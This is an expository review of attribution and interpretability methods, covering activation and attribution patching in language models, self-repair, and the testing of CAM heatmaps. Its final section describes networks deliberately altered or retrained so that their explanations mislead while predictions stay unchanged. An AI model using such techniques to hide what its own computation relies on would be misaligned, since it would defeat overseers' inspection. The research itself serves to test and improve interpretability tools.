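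One unit can also compensate for the loss of another. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, cite two results that suggest this. Zhou and colleagues removed the ten most informative units for a class from one layer of AlexNet, and the probability of detecting that class fell by more than 40% on average. Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from a small network for handwritten digits, and removing a pair often did more damage than removing its two units separately.

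Amjad and colleagues therefore removed units cumulatively, in order of how much each one's output reveals about the class. When they ranked all the units of a digit network together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing units at random, so more informative units appeared less important. Within each layer of the ReLU networks, the relationship was the opposite, with more informative units being more important. The researchers suggest that units in later layers, which tend to be more informative, are also more redundant, so mixing the layers reverses the trend. Ranking maps from several layers in one list could produce the same reversal.

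### Patching in language models

More direct measurements come from language models, which represent each token as a list of numbers. Attention heads update that list by copying information from other tokens, while small fully connected networks, called MLPs, update it by processing each token separately. A head or an MLP unit is roughly equivalent to an activation map.

The standard intervention is activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use two prompts that each name a city, Barcelona or Beijing, and ask for its country. They run the Barcelona prompt, overwrite one component with its value from the Beijing prompt, run the rest of the model and measure how much less likely "Spain" becomes. Patching is a form of removal that uses the component's value on another input as the baseline. Each component needs a separate run, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter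 model, has 2.7 billion MLP units to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

(value in the other prompt − value in this prompt) × gradient

The method scores every component using two forward passes and one backward pass. It is gradient × activation with a different baseline, and it has the same weaknesses.

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank components, then actually patch the highest-ranked ones. An overestimate does little harm because patching corrects it. But an important component with an estimate near zero is never patched, so they focused on two causes of these misses.

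### Attention saturation and cancellation

Map c's problem also occurs with a different function, the softmax that turns an attention head's scores for the available tokens into weights that add up to 1. If there are two tokens and one scores 6 higher than the other, its weight is 0.9975, and the slope of the weight is only 0.0025. If a patch makes that token score 6 lower than the other instead, its weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a fall of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

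Kramár and colleagues correct it by recomputing the softmax with the patched value and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all heads together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Cancellation is harder to fix because a small error in one effect can become a large error in the total. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9 through a later layer, so the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

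Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a model with 24 layers, suppose that blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The sum is 12.2, which GradDrop divides by 23 to get 0.53. That is half the true effect, but the component is much less likely to be overlooked. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer.

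Kramár and colleagues tested both corrections on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. For the attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop raised the estimates for a few MLP units that had been badly underrated. To check whether cancellation had caused the underrating, they divided each unit's direct effect by its total effect, a ratio that would be 4 for map m. For the three worst cases it was 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 for units with any direct effect. The first two are consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects, but the third unit has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

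Cancellation also depends on the particular pair of prompts. GradDrop helped less for averages over many pairs, and in that case Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for MLP units.

### Components that compensate

Real networks also have backups like map m's. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that later components of a language model can change their behaviour to make up for one that has been patched. Researchers call this self-repair. Kramár and colleagues write that, because of self-repair, activation patching results often differ significantly from the direct effect. They doubt that this is a reason to prefer the direct effect, which is easy to compute but misses every component that only prepares information for others.

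Edin and colleagues list three known sources of self-repair: backup attention heads, "erasure" units in the MLPs, and layer normalization, which Rushing and Nanda identified. Layer normalization divides the list of numbers representing a token by the list's overall size. Suppose two components write 3 and 4 to different places in the list. The size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the next layer receives 0.6 and 0.8, or 1.4 in total. Removing the 4 reduces the size to 3, so the remaining 3 becomes 1. The total falls by 0.4, half of the 0.8 that the removed component had supplied.

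Edin and colleagues add a fourth source, inside the attention heads. Suppose two tokens carry the same information and each has an attention weight of about 0.5. If one token's score is removed, softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays the same. These are maps e and f in another form, and the gradient vanishes for a similar reason. Writing s for the attention weights and g for the slope of the output with respect to each weight, the slope with respect to score j is

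sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

When the tokens that hold nearly all the weight have the same g, every term is close to zero. Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most important 1% of attention weights and found it in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times depending on the model and texts. These counts depend on the thresholds they chose, but removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

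### Relevance patching

Recent methods keep the single backward pass but change the gradient. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with coefficients from relevance propagation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as taking the gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass and a modified backward pass. The modified pass treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant and the smooth activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. It also halves the gradient where two signals that depend on the same input are multiplied.

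Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model must work out who received something. The table shows the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching. The "token list" column shows results for patching the whole list of numbers for a token.

| Model | MLPs | Attention | Token list |
|---|---|---|---|
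| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The jump from 0.006 to 0.956 is large, but a few extreme values can sharply lower a correlation. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching is known to fail badly on the first MLP, so the low figures may reflect that layer more than a general failure of the method. Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, improved in every case but still scored well below the others.

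Ignoring a source of self-repair brings the estimates closer to an intervention that includes it, probably because of the baseline. Setting a component to zero shrinks the token's numbers, but swapping in values from a similar prompt tends to leave their overall size unchanged. For example, if (5, 0) becomes (3, 4), the size stays at 5. The gradient at (5, 0) wrongly predicts that the size will shrink by 2, and treating the divisor as constant avoids this error.

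These rules would not rescue e and f. In a ReLU network without normalization or multiplied signals, they leave the gradient as it was.

### Single or joint interventions

Edin and colleagues address duplicates directly. Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), also holds the divisor constant and halves the gradients of products. In addition, it flattens the attention weights during the backward pass. If three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and 0 and the first two carry the same information, the slope formula above gives about 0.0017 for the first token. Halving the scores before the softmax raises this to about 0.019, because the third token, which differs from the others, now has a noticeable weight.

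The flattening seems to matter least of the three changes. On yes-or-no questions with a small LLaMA model, GIM scored 0.69 on a test of how much the prediction depends on the words GIM ranks highest. It scored 0.68 without the flattening, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the constant divisor. Results varied across other models and tasks, and on some GIM did better without the flattening.

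Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, go back to estimating the effect of a single patch and add the second-order term:

estimate = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the component and H the Hessian. This needs one extra backward pass. They argue that the error comes mainly from the later layers, not from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost unrelated to it, and a correction based on local curvature alone produced errors above 750%. They count the AtP* method of Kramár and colleagues among the local fixes, which is a little unfair, since it recomputes the softmax exactly and their comparison leaves it out.

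The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The multi-step version splits the change into five parts and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, who received it | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 54.71 |
| Pythia-410M, who received it | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 34.07 |
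| Llama-3.1-8B, who received it | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | 71.35 |

Five steps nearly eliminate the error in two rows but barely reduce it for fact recall. In Pythia-410M, the change is so large that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after the correction.

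GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Zhang and Wang explain that it was designed to rank connections between components, not the components themselves. Another, simpler reason to expect the disagreement is that GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several duplicates together, while the test measures the effect of changing one alone. For map e, the correct result on that test is 0, and Zhang and Wang's correction would also approach 0, however many steps it took, because it changes e while f stays on.

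Exact single patches are not always the best guide for finding a circuit, the set of connections behind a behaviour. A ranking by single patches would put both e and f at the bottom, and a circuit built from the top of that ranking would contain neither. Edin and colleagues compared methods on a public benchmark, using a score for how well a circuit recovers the model's performance. GIM averaged 2.13, against 0.93 for attribution patching and 1.56 for a version with integrated gradients. For the smaller models, the benchmark also includes real patching of one connection at a time, which scored 2.30 on GPT-2, slightly above GIM's 2.24. On Qwen-2.5, real patching scored 1.21 against GIM's 2.02 on one task and 0.85 against 2.47 on another. On a second score, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, GIM was only about level with integrated gradients.

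## Where the views part: how to test a weighting

Nobody knows the true importance of each activation map in a trained network, so researchers cannot check a proposed weighting directly. They tend to choose a test that resembles their own definition of importance. Gradient × activation, which estimates the effect of removing a map, did best when the test was to remove single filters. LIFT-CAM, which approximates Shapley values, did best when the test was closeness to those values. Most tests also score the finished heatmap, which many different sets of weights could have produced.

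### Average Drop, Average Increase, deletion and insertion

Four measures are common in papers on heatmaps. Each involves hiding parts of the image and recording the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class.

For the first two, researchers multiply the image by the heatmap, pixel by pixel, so that only the bright areas stay visible. If Y is the confidence for the full image and O the confidence for the masked one, the drop is

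max(0, Y − O) / Y × 100

Average Drop is the mean percentage drop in confidence over all images, with a rise counted as 0%, and lower is better. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which O exceeds Y by any amount, and higher is better. Suppose masking lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 for one image and raises it from 0.5 to 0.55 for another. The drops are 25% and 0%, so Average Drop is 12.5% and Average Increase is 50%.

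Deletion removes pixels from the complete image in order, from the brightest in the heatmap to the dimmest. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed. If the heatmap highlights the pixels the network relies on, confidence drops early and the area is small. Insertion adds the pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a large area is better. Both measures depend only on the order of the pixels, while Average Drop and Average Increase also depend on how bright the heatmap is.

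### Score-CAM's results

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM with VGG-16 on 2,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. For the two masking measures, they blacked out half of each image's pixels.

| Method | Average Drop | Average Increase | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.8% | 19.6% | 0.089 | 0.357 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5% | 18.9% | 0.082 | 0.346 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5% | 30.6% | 0.077 | 0.386 |

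Score-CAM scores best on every measure, by a wide margin on the first two. The Score-CAM paper concludes that the method reveals the network's decision process more faithfully than earlier methods.

However, the test is circular. Score-CAM masks the image with each activation map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. Average Drop masks the image with the finished heatmap and again records the network's response. Score-CAM therefore builds its heatmap from regions that already scored well on almost the same test. Its lead shows that these regions are enough for the network to recognize the class, but not which maps the network used when it processed the whole image.

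### A heatmap that explains nothing

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) introduces a meaningless heatmap, "Fake-CAM", to expose the weakness of these measures. It is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. Masking an image with it changes almost nothing, so the model's confidence barely falls. (The paper's formula gives each of the N maps a weight of 1/N, which would produce their average, but the reported results fit a nearly constant heatmap.)

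They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are the results for VGG-16, in percent. The last column is their replacement measure, ADCC, for which higher is better:

| Method | Average Drop | Average Increase | Deletion | Insertion | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 4.09 | 11.59 | 14.95 | 46.29 |
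| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |

Poppi and colleagues state that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on Average Drop and Average Increase for all six networks they tested, but in their own figures Score-CAM has the better Average Increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Fake-CAM's Average Increase is close to 50% because a negligible change to an image raises the confidence about as often as it lowers it.

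Deletion clearly exposes Fake-CAM, but insertion does not, at least for VGG-16, where Fake-CAM beats Grad-CAM by 16 points. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's values are equal, so the pixels appear in a more or less arbitrary order.

The results also depend heavily on the details of the test. Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-CAM by 34 points on Average Drop in this test, but by only 2 in the test by Wang and colleagues, who blacked out half the pixels. On insertion, Grad-CAM is slightly ahead of Grad-CAM++ in their test but 17 points behind in this one. The two studies used different images and masks, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the change in results.

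XGrad-CAM scores worst among the real methods on every measure, even though its total for each map equals gradient × activation, the quantity that best predicted the effect of removing a filter. So a method can weight individual maps better and still produce a heatmap that scores worse.

ADCC combines three quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

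Complexity is the heatmap's overall brightness. To measure coherency, Poppi and colleagues mask the image with its heatmap, compute a new heatmap from the masked image and correlate the two heatmaps. Fake-CAM has a coherency of 100%, but its complexity is also 100%, so its ADCC is close to zero.

The real methods differ less when the metric takes brightness into account. On ResNet-50, Average Drop is 32.99% for Grad-CAM and 8.61% for Score-CAM, but their ADCC scores are 75.27 and 78.14. On both ResNeXt networks, Grad-CAM has the highest ADCC.

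ADCC is still partly circular because it includes Average Drop. A slightly better fake could probably do well on it too. For example, a heatmap that shows the same bright disc in the middle of every picture would have 100% coherency, because it ignores the image. If its complexity were 25% and its Average Drop 40%, its ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 1.33 + 1.67) = 0.75, well above Grad-CAM's score with VGG-16.

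### Benchmarks from 2026

The same circularity appears in recent work. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, studied segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They compared four ways to explain why a network assigned a region to a class:

- a version of Grad-CAM
- a version that multiplies gradient and activation at each position, like HiResCAM
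- an intervention map, made by hiding one square of the image at a time and recording how far the region's average probability falls
- their own method, which combines the second and third

Sakib and colleagues then hid the brightest 20% of pixels in the region and measured how much the region's average probability fell. The intervention map did best, as expected, because the test repeats the procedure that produced the map. But when they started from a blank image and put the same pixels back, the ranking was very different. On SBD, a collection of segmented photographs, the average gain was 0.281 for the Grad-CAM version and 0.097 for the intervention map. On PASCAL VOC, the gains were 0.123 and 0.031. The results varied a lot between runs, and they did no significance tests.

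They explain that broader heatmaps do better on insertion and treat insertion as a secondary check, so deletion is the main evidence for their method. It beat both gradient methods on deletion in every completed comparison, but one would expect this because the method already includes the results of hiding squares.

Some methods now optimize the test score directly. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a search that divides the image into regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the model's response most. With 64 regions, a full search takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the model. The paper improves the search by first looking for a good small set of regions, which in one example raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

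The search maximizes nearly the same quantity that insertion measures, so a high insertion score mostly shows that the search worked. The score is fine for learning which parts of an image are enough to produce the answer, but it is weak evidence that the model relied on those parts in the full image, and it doesn't rank activation maps.

### Randomizing the network

A heatmap like Fake-CAM's looks the same for every network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this fault.

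In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original. If a method explains what the network has learned, its heatmap should change greatly when those weights are replaced. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

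Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop heatmaps, also failed. Guided Backprop's output looked much like that of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly on one of the several similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. On the structural similarity index, its heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

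The test is also easy to pass for any method that uses the later layers. Suppose randomization changes the score in the four-map example from 0.1a + 3b + 5·min(c, 1) + 8d to

8a + 0.1b + 5·min(c, 1) + 3d

| Map | Gradient weight, before | Gradient weight, after | Contribution, before | Contribution, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 80 |
| b | 3 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
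| d | 8 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The order by gradient weight changes from d, b, a, c to a, d, b, c, so the gradient passes. But it ranks c last both times, although c has the second-largest contribution in both networks. Activation strength fails because the maps stay the same. Randomization can therefore rule out a measure that ignores the later layers, but it can't detect one that uses them incorrectly. Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from Score-CAM's pass that its heatmaps can reflect the quality of the model.

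Failing the test is also inconclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images used. Its modified test used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and compared a network trained to name the digit with one trained to name the shape. Guided Backprop and the ordinary gradient both passed this version. Adebayo and colleagues describe their work as a step towards better evaluation rather than "a verdict on existing methods".

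Applied researchers have started to combine these checks. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognize 38 hand signs. They used Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ along with deletion, insertion and weight randomization tests, and concluded that the network's predictions depend on the signing hand.

That finding is useful because the network could have used the classroom in the background, but it doesn't show what the network detects in the hand. Accuracy fell from 96.37% in the main test to 85.18% when Ahmed and Syfullah held out 6 of the 36 signers. The network may have learned something about individual people's hands, such as their size or skin tone. A heatmap would highlight the hand whether or not it had, and only the weights of the individual maps could show the difference.

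### Comparing heatmaps with objects

Another common test compares the heatmap with a box drawn around the object. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the heatmap fell inside the box for 500 ImageNet pictures in which the object filled at most half the image. The share was 63.7% for Score-CAM, 49.3% for Grad-CAM++ and 48.1% for Grad-CAM.

This tests the network and the explanation together. If much of the heatmap lies outside the box, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may really rely on the background.

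Wang and colleagues used Score-CAM to investigate why a network classified a picture of a bicycle as "person". They traced the mistake to the people who appear in most of the bicycle pictures in the training set. If a network had learned to recognize bicycles by their riders, a correct heatmap would highlight the rider. Someone debugging the network would need to see this, but the heatmap would lose points in the box test.

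They also report that Score-CAM can locate objects well even when the network classifies badly, as in one example from a network with 22.0% accuracy. A method can therefore locate objects well without explaining the network's decision well.

### Networks with separate classification heads

To test an explanation separately from the network, researchers can build a network where some parts of the image cannot influence the answer. The unseen-region experiment did this by cutting the connections from the lower part of each map. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) did it with grids of four pictures.

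An earlier grid test, the Grid Pointing Game, gives a network a grid of four pictures of different classes and measures how much of the heatmap for each class falls on the right picture. But an ordinary network processes the whole grid at once. If two of the pictures show different breeds of dog, features of one can raise the score for the other, so a heatmap that highlights both may be correct.

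Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity. They passed each picture through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classification head, the part of the network that turns maps into class scores, so no head could receive anything from the other three pictures. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners to see whether a method would highlight a picture just because it showed the right kind of object.

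Grad-CAM highlighted both copies. Suppose a map detects dogs and has an activation of 5 on each copy and 0 elsewhere. The head for the top left picture depends only on that quarter of the map, with a slope of 4. The average slope over the whole map is 1, so Grad-CAM shows 5 on each copy. The true contributions are 20 from the top left copy and 0 from the other, so half of the heatmap is on the wrong copy.

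The tests covered VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 heatmaps per method in each setting. At the last layer, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM had the same problem as Grad-CAM, while LayerCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each position, did not. For ResNet18, the modification creates the problem. The ordinary network averages each map over all positions, so Grad-CAM's weights are exact for the class score. The modified network has separate heads, and each head's score uses only a quarter of the map.

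Methods that multiply by the gradient at each position were bound to score almost perfectly, as in the unseen-region experiment. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can identify impossible explanations but can't show whether a heatmap is right within the correct picture.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues also question the usual comparisons between Grad-CAM and other gradient methods. Researchers normally apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients to the pixels, so Grad-CAM has to explain only the final part of the network, which is much easier than explaining all of it.

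Much of the difference disappeared when all the methods were applied to the same layers. At the last layer, gradient × activation and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM on the Grid Pointing Game. At early layers, Grad-CAM did poorly. So its reputation for clean heatmaps may owe more to the use of the last layer than to how it weights the maps.

Blurring can have a similar effect. Rao and colleagues smoothed the pixel-level heatmaps from integrated gradients with a filter 257 pixels wide, on images of 448 by 448 pixels. With VGG11, the smoothed heatmaps located the right picture better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so the methods now tended to succeed and fail on the same images.

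Smoothing gradient × input also worked on VGG11, but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which recentres the values inside ResNet18 around zero and so makes the signs of their contributions unreliable. When they added it to VGG11, smoothing stopped helping there too. They suggest the biases of these layers then carry the information about whether a pattern counts for or against the class. If so, gradient × activation may be less reliable in networks with batch normalization, because it attributes none of the bias terms to the maps.

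### Networks altered to change the heatmap

Researchers can also keep the predictions fixed and try to change the explanation. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, added one filter to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. In the simplest version, the filter's map is 100 at every position for every image. The next layer gives this map a very large weight and subtracts a constant that cancels its effect.

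The same trick works in the four-map example. Add a map e that always equals 100, and change the score to

0.1a + 3b + 5·min(c, 1) + 8d + 100e − 10,000

The score is the same as before for every image, including 12.8 for the original. But e has a gradient weight of 100 and adds 10,000 to the heatmap, so the other maps become invisible.

Setting map e to zero doesn't solve the problem, because the score then falls by 10,000 points. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline would also give e 10,000 points. Only a baseline such as e's average of 100 gives it a contribution of 0. Map e resembles the massive activations in language models in this respect.

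Viering and colleagues made four altered networks. The second shows a smiley face as the heatmap for every image. The third shows a pattern that depends on the image but is unrelated to the prediction. The fourth shows the normal heatmap unless the image contains a particular sticker, in which case it highlights the sticker. On ImageNet, the original network's accuracy was 71.592%, and the first three altered networks had accuracies of 71.594%, 71.594% and 71.592%. The fourth matched the original's accuracy exactly, with and without stickers.

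The third network is the clearest example of sensitivity without contribution. It adds a sawtooth function of the extra map to every class score. The function climbs with a slope of 100 but drops back to zero whenever it reaches 0.01. The gradient is therefore large, although the map never adds more than 0.01 points. Removing the map would reveal this with any baseline. A contrastive gradient would also reveal it, because the function adds the same amount to every class score and cancels out when one score is subtracted from another.

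Viering and colleagues don't consider Grad-CAM broken for normally trained networks. But they point out that nobody has established which properties a network needs for Grad-CAM's heatmaps to be correct, so ordinary training might produce a failure by accident. Anyone who inspects the network's structure can easily spot the alterations they made.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, kept the structure of VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 but continued training them with an extra penalty that pushed the heatmaps towards a chosen target. One version made the heatmaps highlight the borders of every picture. Another swapped the heatmaps for elephant and fire engine in pictures that contained both. ImageNet accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for the network's first answer and about 1 point when five answers were allowed.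 Training a network to distort the heatmaps of one explanation method often distorted those of other methods too.

Heo and colleagues call the new explanations false, but they are less clearly false than those in the work by Viering and colleagues, because further training changes how the network computes its answer. At the last layer of ResNet50, Grad-CAM's weights are still exact for the class score after this training. If the heatmap has moved to the edges, the positive part of the score comes from the edges of the maps.

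The network may still be using the object in the middle of the picture. Each position in a deep map depends on more pixels than it covers, so training could move information about the object to positions near the edge. Laying the heatmap over the image would then be misleading, even if every map had the correct weight.
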